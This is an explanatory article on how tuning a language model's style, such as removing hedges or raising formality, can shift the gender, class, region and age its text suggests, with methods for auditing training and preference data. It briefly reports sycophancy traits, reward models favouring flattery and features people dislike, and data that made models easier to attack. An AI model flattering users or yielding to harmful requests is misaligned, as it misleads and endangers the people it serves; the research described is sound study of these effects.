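# Measuring How Tuning a Language Model's Style Changes the Gender, Class, Region and Age Its Text Suggests

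## How writing style suggests who is writing

Developers can adjust the writing style of language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They may want answers that are shorter, more direct, or less padded with "perhaps" and "I think". Readers use some of these features to guess a writer's gender, age, class and region. So a change meant to make text clearer can also change who seems to have written it. Measuring this side effect takes tools from machine learning and from sociolinguistics, the study of how language varies between social groups.

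Suppose someone asks why a houseplant's leaves have turned yellow. One person replies, "I think it might be getting a bit too much water, so perhaps let the soil dry out first?" Another replies, "It's getting too much water. Let the soil dry out." The advice is nearly the same, but the first reply expresses less certainty, which is hard to remove without slightly changing the content. What does each reply suggest about its writer?

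Neither reply mentions a gender or an age, but a reader who believes the familiar stereotype that men are direct and women tentative will lean towards thinking a woman wrote the longer one. The communication researcher Nicholas Palomares set out to debunk that stereotype, according to UC Davis' *Communication prof debunks a stereotype*. The reader's guess is based on the reply's *hedges*, words or phrases that weaken commitment to a claim ("I think", "might", "a bit" and "perhaps"). For such a reader, these hedges are an *identity signal*, meaning any property of a text that makes one gender, class, region or age of writer seem more likely than another.

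### Tuning a style, and whose style it is

*Style-tuning* is any change to how a model writes that aims to keep the content the same, and the *tuned feature* is what the developer wants to change, here the hedging. The easiest method is to add a prompt, such as "be brief and don't hedge", to the user's question. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on texts in the wanted style, which alters its weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. Preference training also alters the weights, but people or another model first pick the better of two answers, and training then makes answers like the preferred one more likely. Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged and adds a pattern associated with the wanted style to the model's internal activity while it writes.

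Computer scientists use the term "style transfer" for changing the style of an existing text. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger, 2021) defines it as learning p(t′ | s, t), the probability of a new text t′ given an original text t and a desired stylistic attribute s. A successful output shows the new attribute, keeps the original meaning and reads as though a human wrote it. These criteria don't cover who the writer seems to be, so a rewrite can meet all of them and still sound like a different person.

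The same survey separates styles that people choose, such as formality, from styles that express an author's personal characteristics unintentionally. Hedging can be either, because a writer may hedge deliberately or out of lifelong habit. A developer who reduces a model's hedging cannot remove only the deliberate kind.

This matters most when the model could misrepresent a real writer. *Author identity* is the actual demographic group of the person who wrote a text. *Perceived identity* is the group that readers think the writer belongs to. When a model answers the houseplant question in its own voice, there is no human author, so only perceived identity can be measured. When a job applicant pastes in a cover letter and asks the model to tighten it, both exist. The edit may do damage in two separate ways, by pushing readers towards a different guess about the applicant or by leaving them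 with less to go on.

### From a hedge to a stance to a group

In some languages, grammar marks the speaker's gender. A Polish speaker, for example, has to choose a masculine or feminine verb to say "I went". English mostly lacks such markers. Its hedges, such as "perhaps", are frequency markers, which every group uses at somewhat different rates, so their link to gender needs another explanation.

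The most influential explanation comes from the linguistic anthropologist Elinor Ochs, who wrote in 1992 that "few features of language directly and exclusively index gender". To *index* something is to point to it in context, as smoke points to fire. Mary Bucholtz explains the argument in her chapter of *Stance*, the collection Jaffe edited (2009). A linguistic form points directly to a stance, the speaker's attitude towards what they are saying or whom they are addressing. "Perhaps", for example, signals tentativeness. If people believe that women are more tentative, the word also points indirectly to women. Over time, people stop noticing the connection through tentativeness, and the word itself starts to sound feminine.

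The middle step makes the theory useful for anyone tuning a model because it predicts that the same softening can suggest quite different people. Bucholtz discusses Scott Kiesling's recordings of American fraternity members. In one, a player in a game of Monopoly demands a property from his friend, then adds "dude". The word softens the blunt order, much as "perhaps" might, but it also conveys a stance of cool solidarity that listeners associate with young men. A developer therefore can't assume that softer wording will always sound more feminine.

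Bucholtz cautions that indirect links are usually to specific social types, such as Ochs's example of the child-oriented, middle-class mother, and seldom to women in general. She also cautions that a single feature is typically not enough to evoke a type, because styles consist of features that occur together. If that is right, removing only the hedges from a reply might change a reader's guess about the writer less than also removing its exclamation marks and warm opening.

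### What the evidence says about hedging and gender

The modern argument over tentative speech starts with *Language and Woman's Place* (1973), in which Robin Lakoff, a linguist at Berkeley, claimed that American society teaches girls to avoid strong statements, then refuses to take them seriously when they are women because they talk that way. Her examples were tag questions ("isn't it?"), answers that rise in pitch like questions, and very polite requests. She hardly discusses hedging in the narrow sense, though a footnote treats the "so" in "I feel so unhappy!" as a way of hedging.

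Robin Lakoff drew her data mainly from introspection, and also from the speech of her acquaintances and from television. Her impression was that women made more use of tag questions that soften an opinion the speaker already holds, though she conceded that she had no "precise statistical evidence" for this. She distinguished these from tags that ask for a missing fact, as when a baseball fan without glasses asks whether the runner was out, and tags that make small talk about the heat. The popular version of her claim is less careful about these differences in function.

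Lakoff did not think "women's language" was inherently feminine. She wrote that admiring adjectives such as "lovely" and "divine" signal "out of power", and she noted that upper-class British men and American professors could use them too, so they signal class as much as gender. Kira Hall (2004), in *Language and Marginalized Places*, reads "women's language" as the way of speaking that a culture associates with women, which Lakoff herself repeatedly called a stereotype. On that reading, Lakoff was describing perceived identity, and counts of how women actually talk can neither confirm nor refute her claims.

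In 1990 the linguist Janet Holmes published a study of hedges and boosters (words that strengthen a claim, such as "definitely") in women's and men's speech. It belongs to a line of work showing that one form can serve several functions. According to Dixon and Foster's *Gender and Hedging* (1997), by 1995 she was arguing that women's hedges express warmth towards the listener and that it is typically men who hedge because they are imprecise or unsure. If she was right, two people could say "sort of" equally often and mean different things by it. An instruction to cut every hedge would then remove friendliness from one person's message and doubt from another's.

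The best summary of how often each gender uses these forms is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. *Women Are More Likely Than Men to Use Tentative Language, Aren't They?* (Leaper and Robnett, 2011) combined 29 studies with 3,502 participants. It found that women used more tentative language, with a Cohen's d of 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.32). Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 counts as small and anything lower as negligible. The gap was 0.15 for hedges, 0.23 for tag questions, 0.33 for expressions of uncertainty and 0.38 for intensifiers such as "really", though the differences between these forms could easily be due to chance. Dropping the most extreme tenth of the samples cut the overall figure to 0.15.

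The gap also depended on the circumstances:

| What differed between studies | Larger gap (d) | Smaller gap (d) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of conversation | over 10 minutes: 0.37 | up to 10 minutes: 0.19 | yes |
| Participants | undergraduates: 0.31 | others: 0.10 | yes |
| Setting | laboratory: 0.28 | elsewhere: 0.09 | yes |
| Number of people | groups: 0.43 | pairs: 0.18 | marginal (p = 0.08) |
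| Company | same gender: 0.37 | mixed: 0.21 | no |
| Activity | set task: 0.25 | free conversation: 0.09 | no |

Every study of undergraduates took place in a laboratory, so the rows for participants and setting may reflect a single effect. Leaper and Robnett interpret the overall pattern as a sign that women's tentativeness comes from sensitivity to other people much more than from a lack of assertiveness. One of their own results weakens this interpretation. They had predicted that sensitivity would produce a larger gap in pairs and assertiveness a larger gap in groups, and the gap was larger in groups. Comparing same-gender with mixed company might have tested whether women hedge because men hold more power, but only five samples were same-gender. The evidence that the gap is small on average, and close to zero in some settings, looks solid, but its cause remains unclear.

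These numbers may also not apply to a chatbot's writing, because all of the studies observed people talking face to face. UC Davis' *Women Are Sort of More Tentative Than Men, Aren't They?* reports that Palomares had people write e-mails and found no gender difference in tentativeness on neutral topics, such as recommending a restaurant. A difference appeared when the topic clashed with the writer's gender. Taylor's *Hedging but no "Feminine" Adjectives* studied prepared speech and found more tag questions from women in business-themed TED talks, but no sign of the adjectives that Lakoff had assigned to them. None of this work involves a language model, so the claim that an assistant will sound more masculine if its developer reduces its hedging is an inference from studies of human speakers.

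### More than two ways to write

Everything so far compares an average woman with an average man. In *Gender Identity and Lexical Variation in Social Media*, Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen (2012) object to starting with that comparison, though their first result seems to support it. They gathered 9.2 million posts by 14,464 American Twitter users, inferred each user's gender from the first name, and trained a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) on the 10,000 most frequent words and symbols. It guessed the gender of users it had not seen with 88% accuracy. Many of the items that distinguished the genders were the expected ones, with "um", "omg" and emoticons leaning female, and swear words and the names of teams and products leaning male.

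Then they grouped the same users by vocabulary alone, without giving the algorithm anyone's gender. Of the 17 clusters large enough to report, 14 were at least 60% one gender, so gender clearly shaped how people wrote. But several clusters reversed the averages. Women overall used slightly fewer standard dictionary words than men, 74.2 per hundred against 74.9. The most female cluster, 90% women, used more than men did, at 75.6, and far fewer informal spellings such as "nah" and "haha". Its most characteristic word was "hubs", short for husband, and its members may have been older than the rest. A mostly male cluster with features of African-American English used only 69.0 dictionary words per hundred, fewer than women overall. Users in four male-leaning clusters swore less than the average woman, and two of these clusters seemed to consist of people posting about work in technology and marketing.

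This result makes the effects of style-tuning harder to measure with a single score running from female to male. A rewrite that moves a text away from the female average could make it resemble the writing of marketing professionals or of older married women, and the score would not distinguish between them. Such a score can still detect a shift, given its 88% accuracy, and Bamman and colleagues accept that two categories may be adequate for prediction. They object that an analysis that assumes two categories can only find two. Their own study partly shares this problem, since it also sorts people into women and men by first name.

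Subject matter can also make men and women appear to write in different styles. Bamman and colleagues cite Susan Herring and John Paolillo's study of blogs, in which frequent use of pronouns was associated with women, and frequent use of prepositions and longer words with men. These differences arose because women had written more of the diary blogs, and they disappeared when the researchers compared diary blogs only with each other and did the same for link-sharing blogs.

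The sociolinguist Penelope Eckert proposes that a linguistic form has a field of possible meanings, and that which of them a listener hears depends on the situation. Saying "walkin'" for "walking" can suggest that someone is uneducated, easygoing or unpretentious. Whether a listener hears class, region or only a relaxed mood depends on who else talks that way in that setting. Writers' social networks also seem to matter. Among women on Twitter, the tenth whose language the classifier rated most female had networks that were 77% female on average, compared with 40% for the tenth it rated least female. Treating the second group as classification errors would hide this link between women's language and their social networks.

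### Why a small difference can hold up a strong stereotype

A hedge should give a careful reader little evidence of the writer's gender. If the gender difference in hedging is d = 0.15, and hedging rates in each gender follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen woman hedges more than a randomly chosen man about 54% of the time. In a group with equal numbers of women and men, someone who guessed gender from hedging alone would be right about 53% of the time. Even among the 5% of the group who hedge most, only about 58% would be women.

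Weak cues can add up to an accurate guess. About 250 cues as weak as this one would together give 88% accuracy if they were independent, and a classifier can find many cues in 10,000 words. Two sentences about a houseplant contain too few, so a person who guesses confidently after reading them must rely on something besides the text.

A hedge only slightly raises the chance that a writer is a woman, but readers can treat it as a direct sign of one. This is partly due to the shortcut Ochs described, in which readers stop considering the tentativeness that links hedging to women. Repetition also contributes. Leaper and Robnett point out that small effects can matter when they persist over long periods, and that a woman who hedges only a little more than most men may strike listeners as polite or unassertive compared with people who almost never hedge. Social pressure also maintains the pattern.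 In Lakoff's account, adults scold or mock a girl who "talks rough", which teaches everyone who hears it how girls are supposed to sound. Readers who guess an anonymous writer's gender rarely find out whether they were right, so experience does little to correct the belief.

The belief can be much stronger than the difference behind it, so counting hedges cannot show what readers will conclude from them. Lakoff suggested a more direct test but did not run it. People would be given two sentences, identical except that one has "oh dear" where the other has "shit", and asked which one a man said. Later researchers have taken a similar approach, collecting readers' ratings of gendered style. The answers may also depend on the reader. Leaper and Robnett cite evidence that women are more likely to interpret tentative speech as sensitivity to others, and men as a lack of assertiveness.

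## Checking whether style labels and training data already carry identity

Readers' stereotypes link styles to groups, but the examples that teach a model a style can create links too, sometimes through words that have nothing to do with the style. Suppose a developer wants more formal replies and fine-tunes a model on restaurant reviews that carry the labels "formal" and "informal". If women happened to write most of the informal reviews, a model that learns to write like the formal ones also learns to write less like women. In an invented corpus of 2,000 reviews, the counts might be:

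| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Formal | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The usual correlation for such a table is phi, which runs from −1 to 1 and equals 0 when the two labels are unrelated. To get it, multiply the two cells on one diagonal, subtract the product of the other two, and divide by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

φ = (700 × 700 − 300 × 300) / √(1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000) = 0.4

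If women use "lovely" in 20% of their reviews and men in 10%, regardless of formality, the word appears in 17% of the informal reviews (0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 10%) and 13% of the formal ones. A model that reproduces the formal reviews will therefore use "lovely" 4 percentage points less often than one that reproduces the informal reviews, a difference equal to 0.4 of the 10-point gap between women and men. With totals as even as these, the two models will also differ by 0.4 of every other gender difference unrelated to formality.

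Identity labels measure author identity if they come from surveys of the writers, but perceived identity if they come from raters' guesses. Style labels can carry perceived gender too, if raters called some reviews informal partly because they sounded feminine. Having equal numbers of women and men in each row wouldn't remove that influence.

### How style-transfer researchers met the problem

Dabas, Madaan and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Transfer of Multiple Style Attributes in Text*, wanted to turn women's reviews into text that sounded both male and formal. They used millions of Yelp reviews, with gender labels that earlier researchers had inferred from usernames, and a separate set of Yahoo Answers sentences labeled for formality. Their formality classifier rated 88.1% of the Yelp text informal, and they warned that any model trained on it to change gender would also make the text more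 informal.

Their corpus had a different fault from the invented one. Almost all of its text was informal, which can pull a model towards informality whichever gender its output is meant to suggest. Gender and formality were nearly uncorrelated, with women's and men's test reviews averaging 0.167 and 0.169 for formality on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who checked only the correlation would miss the problem, so it helps to compare the corpus's average style with the model's ordinary output too.

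One of the three models that Dabas and colleagues trained to change only gender also lowered formality, as predicted. That model translates a sentence into French and then generates English in the target style. It raised the average "male" score of women's reviews from 0.242 to 0.502, while formality fell from 0.167 to 0.102. The other two models left formality almost unchanged. Chaining a gender model with a formality model did not solve the problem. One such chain produced text that scored less formal than the input, and much of it was nonsense.

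Their own system duplicates sentences from the rarer formality class until the classes balance, then trains one model with feedback from both a gender classifier and a formality classifier. It reached 0.751 for "male" and 0.241 for "formal". The published comparison does not separate the effects of balancing and joint feedback. The system also sometimes changed the content, as when it rewrote "the people are always super friendly" as praise for the food.

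The user study is weaker still. Dabas and colleagues recruited 15 humanities graduates and graduate students who had worked on raising awareness of gender bias, and asked whether thoughts of the writer's gender had affected how they read ten reviews. The same people then judged the rewrites, and 11 of them picked the new system's as the more male and formal. Even if the sample were random, 11 out of 15 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 45% to 92%, and these readers had just been asked about gender. The paper also describes the ten reviews as informal in one place and formal in another, and reports that 65% of users felt better after reading the rewrites, which is impossible with 15 people.

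A better way to separate one trait from another is to have people with different, recorded traits describe the same thing. Kang, Gangal and Hovy (2019) built a dataset like this, PASTEL, in *(Male, Bachelor) and (Female, Ph.D) have different connotations*. They asked 501 crowd workers for their gender, age, education, ethnicity, country and politics, then showed them stories told in five pictures and had them write a sentence for each picture, producing about 41,000 sentences. In a pilot, workers who saw a reference sentence mostly repeated it with small changes. Workers given a few keywords with each picture wrote the most varied sentences, but they followed the reference content less closely, and a measure of word overlap with it fell from 0.37 to 0.17.

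Unlike the restaurant reviews, PASTEL makes it possible to compare women with men of similar age, education and political leaning. Kang and colleagues trained a separate gender classifier for each combination of two age bands, two education levels and two political leanings. This improved prediction more than training on everyone together did. Such control is needed because the same word can signal more than one trait. In the word lists, "happy" was among the strongest signs of both a woman writer and a writer without a degree, so a developer who tones down a model's cheerfulness might shift perceived gender and perceived class together.

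Women made up 68% of PASTEL's workers, an imbalance that is easy to correct for. A bigger worry is that workers were instructed to let their own persona show in their writing. Some may have exaggerated it, in which case PASTEL overstates the differences between groups.

Kang and Hovy (2019), in *Style is NOT a single variable*, trained one classifier on 15 styles, including formality, gender, age and education, then ran it on a million tweets and correlated its predictions. Predicted formality correlated with a predicted master's degree, and predicted informality with a predicted high-school education. Because styles are linked, changing one may change others, a risk they call "style drift".

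These are correlations between a classifier's guesses, and nobody knew the tweeters' real education. A single network made both predictions, so if it had learned to treat long words as a sign of both formality and a master's degree, the two predictions would correlate regardless of who was tweeting. Two people rated the pairings as plausible, but a pairing can seem plausible because it matches a stereotype. Kang and Hovy warn readers, in capitals, to be very careful with these results. The results give a developer reason to check perceived class after tuning formality, but no estimate of how much it will change.

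### Why a good formality score proves little

Using a formality classifier to check whether tuning made the output more formal is nearly circular if the classifier learned from the same lopsided corpus. In the invented reviews, 57% of texts containing "lovely" are informal, compared with 49% of texts without it. Deleting the word therefore improves the formality score, although by construction the word has nothing to do with formality. A developer who uses the score as a training signal rewards the model for removing signs of women's writing.

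High accuracy on held-out reviews doesn't show that a classifier has learned formality, because those reviews come from the same corpus and have the same correlation between formality and gender. A classifier that ignored formality and used only the writer's gender would be right on 1,400 of the 2,000 reviews, or 70%. Measuring accuracy separately in each cell of the table would reveal the problem, because this classifier would get every informal review by a woman and every formal review by a man right, and the other 600 wrong. Real classifiers fall between this extreme and relying only on formality, so the sign to look for is a marked drop in accuracy on women's formal reviews and men's informal ones.

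Kang and Hovy show that a classifier can score much higher on text from its training corpus than on text from elsewhere. Their classifier scored 89.9 out of 100 for formality on held-out sentences from the training corpus, measured by F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms. It scored 35.0 on 500 texts from mixed sources, which crowd workers had labelled for all 15 styles. The average over all styles fell from 65.9 to 40.7. Part of the drop may come from the new labelling scheme, which also let workers answer "neutral", but a developer could hardly rely on a score that depends this much on where the text came from.

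### Auditing preference data

Preference training often relies on a reward model, which learns to score new answers by comparing chosen and rejected answers to the same prompt. Developers then use those scores to train the assistant. The scores can carry identity if raters tend to choose answers that sound like one group.

One can check this by scoring both answers in every pair for the identity signals of interest, such as hedges per hundred words or a gender classifier's rating, then subtracting the rejected answer's score from the chosen one's and averaging the differences. The comparison must stay within each prompt because prompts also influence style. *It's How You Ask* (2026) took real workplace prompts and added wording that earlier research had found to be more common among women, such as collective pronouns. This affected the replies in ways that mirroring of the input's style could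 not fully explain. If chosen answers were compared with rejected answers to other people's prompts, differences between the users would look like raters' preferences.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) provide a template in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, though they applied it to features such as length and jargon rather than identity. For each feature, they sorted 2,500 pairs from the training data of popular reward models into a two-by-two table by whether the chosen answer had the feature and whether the rejected one did. Only pairs in which the answers differ on the feature are informative. When just one answer used list formatting, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and for jargon the figure was 54.4%.

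An identity audit would work the same way. For example, a gender classifier might score the two answers about equally in 400 of 1,000 pairs. If raters chose the more feminine-sounding answer in 240 of the other 600 (40%, 95% confidence interval 36% to 44%), training on these pairs would probably push the model away from sounding feminine.

It remains to find out why. Raters may dislike hedging, or long answers, or something else about the answers that sound feminine. A logistic regression can help to separate these, with Δ standing for the difference between the two answers:

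log-odds of choosing answer A = α + β × Δidentity + γ × Δlength + δ × Δdirectness

If β is near zero once the equation includes directness, any effect on the identity the text suggests comes through directness. If β stays clearly negative, raters are rejecting feminine-sounding answers that are just as short and direct as the ones they prefer. Rebalancing can remove the second effect but not the first, because an answer without hedges will sound less feminine to a reader who associates hedges with women, whoever wrote it.

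Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, ran a regression of this kind, controlling for length, on seven preference datasets. They first used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a text's numerical representation into separate features, to discover how the answers in each dataset differ. Raters' tastes turned out to depend heavily on the dataset:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in predicted win rate |
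|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14% |
| HH-RLHF | gives advice without asking clarifying questions | +7% |
| Reddit | gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8% |
| Reddit | uses informal language or slang | +7% |
| PRISM (contentious topics) | asserts definitive opinions | −8% |

An informal tone won votes on LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots, but the largest effect in PRISM was a dislike of informality. Swapping one dataset for another may therefore reverse the pressure on hedging or informality, along with any identity signal that goes with it. Two other studies suggest that this pressure is common. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) lists "a more direct messaging style" among the ten features with the largest weights in predicting Reddit users' preferences. *DSPA* (2026) found that the internal features most relevant to preference mostly concern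 things like tone, hedging and clarification, and seldom specific concepts.

In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. Even a difference this small can matter, because reward models can exaggerate patterns in their training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature and had both people and reward models choose between them. The features had a mean correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's, so the model tended to favour features that people slightly disliked.

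The audit should record the source of each answer in a separate column. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that some reward models favour or penalise the recognisable styles of particular model families. The effect explained about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average, and 4% to 16% for individual models. If most of the chosen answers came from one chatbot, an apparent preference for masculine-sounding text may be a preference for that chatbot's style.

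### Rebalancing, and its limits

The simplest repair is to weight each cell of the table by its expected count if the labels were unrelated, divided by its actual count. In the invented corpus, every cell should hold 500 reviews. Informal reviews by women and formal reviews by men get a weight of 500/700, or 0.71, and the other two cells get 500/300, or 1.67. This reduces phi to zero but loses some precision, since the 2,000 weighted reviews carry about as much information as 1,680 unweighted ones. Duplicating sentences, as Dabas and colleagues did, has a similar effect but makes it easier for a model to memorise the copies.

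Preference pairs need more care because reweighting them can weaken the style the developer set out to teach, in this case directness. This would happen if feminine-sounding answers also tend to be less direct and the 240 pairs in which the feminine-sounding answer won got a weight of 1.25, while the 360 in which it lost got 0.83. It is safer to compute the weights separately for pairs in which the chosen answer was more direct, less direct or about equally direct.

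Developers can also change the pairs. Movva and colleagues flipped up to 1,000 labels in LMArena data where users had voted against refusals of harmful requests, and the resulting reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% with no measurable loss elsewhere. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model add an unwanted feature to the rejected answers, then trained reward models on the new pairs. The average gap between how often reward models and people preferred the features fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, though disagreement with people rose slightly for list formatting and flattery. Using the same method for identity would be a mistake, because if the added feature were a feminine-sounding style, the reward model would learn that feminine-sounding answers are worse. The new pairs would have to favour each version equally often.

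The closest thing to an identity audit concerns African American Language, which signals ethnicity most directly but may also suggest region or class to listeners. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) scored preference datasets with a dialect classifier and found that the variety was underrepresented. It then tested 17 reward models on answers in mainstream English and the same answers converted by software into African American Language. All 17 preferred the mainstream version, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03. On pairs written by people, however, six models preferred mainstream English and nine preferred African American Language. The software's output may partly explain the difference, since speakers had rated one of its two components only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. The human-written pairs are also imperfect, because most are social media posts with no prompt. The results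 are better evidence that dialect affects reward models' scores than of which dialect the models favor.

A balanced dataset does not guarantee a neutral reward model. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested 16 reward models on sentences that differ in the gender of a word such as a pronoun. Six leaned male, four leaned female and six showed no clear lean, although many were trained on overlapping data. The test covers the people a text mentions, not how its writer sounds, but it suggests that developers should audit the trained reward model as well as the training pairs.

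### Predicting the shift from the model's internal activity

Fine-tuning data often has no rejected answers. The model's own reply to the same prompt can stand in for one, and this is the idea behind a method that Chen and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025) to predict changes in traits such as sycophancy. They first have the model answer a set of questions under instructions that bring out the trait, and again under instructions that suppress it. Subtracting the average internal activity in the second case from that in the first gives a direction, v, that represents the trait. Next, they run the model on each training prompt twice, once followed by the training answer and once by the model's own answer, and measure how far apart the two lie along v:

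predicted shift = average of (activity on training answer − activity on own answer) · v

The dot means projection, the distance in the direction of v. A positive result predicts that training on the data will strengthen the trait.

Generating an answer to every prompt takes a lot of compute. *DataShield* (2026) uses an approximation that needs less, subtracting the activity at the prompt's last token (the last word or piece of a word) from the average over the training answer. Its direction represents compliance with requests, including harmful ones. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 highest-scoring samples made two models much easier to attack, while fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-scoring samples preserved their safety. So projections can identify individual examples that change a model's behaviour, at least for compliance.

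Using the method for gender or class would require a direction for identity, which is harder to get. A model told to write "as a woman" may produce a caricature or mention a husband, and the direction would then represent stereotypes or subject matter. Researchers could instead run the model over sentences from PASTEL that women and men, matched on age and education, wrote about the same pictures, then subtract one group's average activations from the other's. That direction would represent author identity. To get a direction for perceived identity, they would have to sort the sentences by readers' guesses. How the direction is obtained is likely to matter, since *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that different ways of eliciting a persona bring out different facets of it.

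The identity direction will probably also overlap with the direction for the tuned feature. If the model's direction for "sounds like a woman" partly encodes hedging, any dataset with few hedges will score as masculine. A developer can subtract the hedging component from the identity direction and report predictions from both the full and reduced directions. The full direction estimates the total shift, and the reduced one estimates how much would remain if hedging stayed the same. Neither estimate is much use until someone has fine-tuned models on several datasets and checked that the predicted shifts match the measured ones.

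*From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes a method that needs no identity direction. It averages the model's internal activity over a dataset, then, without training on it, adds that average to the model's activity during responses to test prompts and observes the behaviour. Developers could count hedges in the resulting text or show it to readers. These forecasting methods have mostly targeted unsafe behaviour, so using them for identity is an extrapolation. Even for unsafe behaviour, *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) concluded that forecasts are not yet reliable enough to guide the choice of training data, after testing predictions of broad misalignment from fine-tuning sets of 1,000 examples.

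## Defining the shift and building a fair comparison

Until such forecasts improve, a developer has to measure what the tuned model actually writes. The basic method is to give the same prompts to the model before and after tuning and score every answer for an identity signal, s. The score might be a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 100, of how likely it is that a woman wrote the answer. For prompt i, the difference is

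dᵢ = s(tuned answer i) − s(baseline answer i)

and the *off-target shift* is the mean of d over all the prompts. When a model edits human writing, each original text forms a pair with its rewrite.

Stronger tuning usually causes a bigger shift, so a fair comparison of two tuning methods needs the shift per unit of change in the tuned feature:

shift per unit = mean change in s ÷ mean change in the tuned feature

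Suppose a prompt removes 3 hedges per hundred words and lowers the score by 6 points, while fine-tuning removes only 1 hedge and lowers it by 5. The score then falls by 2 points per hedge removed with the prompt and by 5 with fine-tuning. One should divide the average score change by the average change in hedges, rather than average the ratios for individual prompts, because some answers had almost no hedges to remove, and dividing by a number near zero gives absurd results. The ratio also doesn't isolate the effect of deleting a hedge, since tuning usually changes other features too.

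Dividing like this assumes the shift grows in proportion to the tuning, which a developer can check by tuning at several strengths. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini increasingly warm prompts, and its accuracy on school maths problems fell steadily from 0.915 to 0.846. Other effects grow unevenly. According to *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023), correcting only the overt errors in people's writing lowered the accuracy of guessing their native language by 3.8 points, and rewriting for fluency lowered it far more.

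### Signal loss and compression

*Signal loss* applies only where someone has recorded who the writers really are. It is the fall in how well a classifier or a reader can predict author identity:

signal loss = accuracy on the originals − accuracy on the rewrites

*Compression* is a fall in the spread of the signal across texts. The usual measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean:

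compression ratio = variance of s in baseline texts ÷ variance of s in tuned texts

A ratio above 1 means the texts have become more alike. An example with four invented writers shows that each quantity can change while the others stay the same. In this example, the classifier outputs "woman" for any score above 50.

| | Woman A | Woman B | Man C | Man D | Mean | Variance | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
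| Originals | 60 | 80 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 500 | 4 |
| Shift only | 65 | 85 | 25 | 45 | 55 | 500 | 4 |
| Signal loss only | 40 | 80 | 20 | 60 | 50 | 500 | 2 |
| Compression only | 55 | 65 | 35 | 45 | 50 | 125 | 4 |

In the signal-loss row, the shift averages zero only because the women's scores fell by 10 points on average and the men's rose by 10. This is a good reason to report the shift for each group of authors as well as overall.

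A larger uniform shift would also lower accuracy. If every score rose by 15, Man D would reach 55 and the classifier would misclassify him as a woman. The two groups would still be as far apart as before, and a cut-off of 65 would classify all four writers correctly. Signal loss is therefore best calculated twice, once with the original classifier and once with one retrained on the rewritten texts. If only the original classifier fails, the rewritten texts still contain the information about the writers, but in a different form.

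In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on people's own writing and applied them to versions that language models had polished. The F1 score fell from 0.694 to 0.623 for gender and from 0.351 to 0.260 for age. Random guessing would score 0.495 for gender and 0.244 for age, so although the two falls are similar in size, rewriting removed about 36% of the classifiers' advantage over guessing for gender and 85% for age. Some of this loss may reflect a shift in the gender and age the text suggests, because the classifiers also began to guess "male" and "older" more often.

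The same study measured compression in the complexity of the writing, not in an identity signal. When Llama 3 rephrased 1,000 Reddit stories, the variance in complexity fell from 0.0091 to 0.0045, a ratio of 2.0 (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 2.3). The variance seemed to rise, from 0.0090 to 0.0111, when the model corrected the grammar of 1,000 research abstracts.

Readers' impressions of writers can also become less varied. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs of political opinion and had chatbots produce alternative versions. Another 10,017 people then rated the writers. With AI, writers seemed more confident, a shift of 7.8 points on a 100-point scale, and the standard deviation of their perceived confidence fell from 24.1 to 20.5, a compression ratio of about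 1.4.

### Choosing what to compare with

If a prompt sets the style, the natural baseline is the same model with the same prompt minus the style instruction. Finding a baseline for fine-tuning is harder because the training texts differ from the model's usual output in more than style, so some differences between the tuned and untouched models may come from those other features of the texts.

A recent disagreement over warmth shows how much a fair comparison matters. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 1,617 real conversations, rewrote the chatbot's side to be warmer, and fine-tuned five models on the result. Error rates on factual and medical questions rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. As a control, they trained two of the models on the same conversations with cold (direct, concise and emotionally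 neutral) answers. Changes in those models' error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so they concluded that warmth itself caused the extra errors.

Shi and colleagues rebuilt the dataset at about ten times the size and added a control trained on the original answers, whose warmth they had not changed. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.74 on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, before training, and 0.65 after training on either the warm or the original answers. Warm training seems to lower the score by 9 points when compared with the untouched model, but makes no difference when compared with the control. On the maths problems, the control scored 0.25, much worse than the warm version's 0.41.

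The two studies don't quite contradict each other. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, while Shi and colleagues used much smaller ones, which may forget more when trained on new material. A developer tuning for directness can't use the cold control, because it also trains the model to give direct, concise answers, which is the treatment being tested. The placebo model has to be trained on the same prompts with answers of ordinary directness, and the shift to report is the tuned model's score minus the placebo model's.

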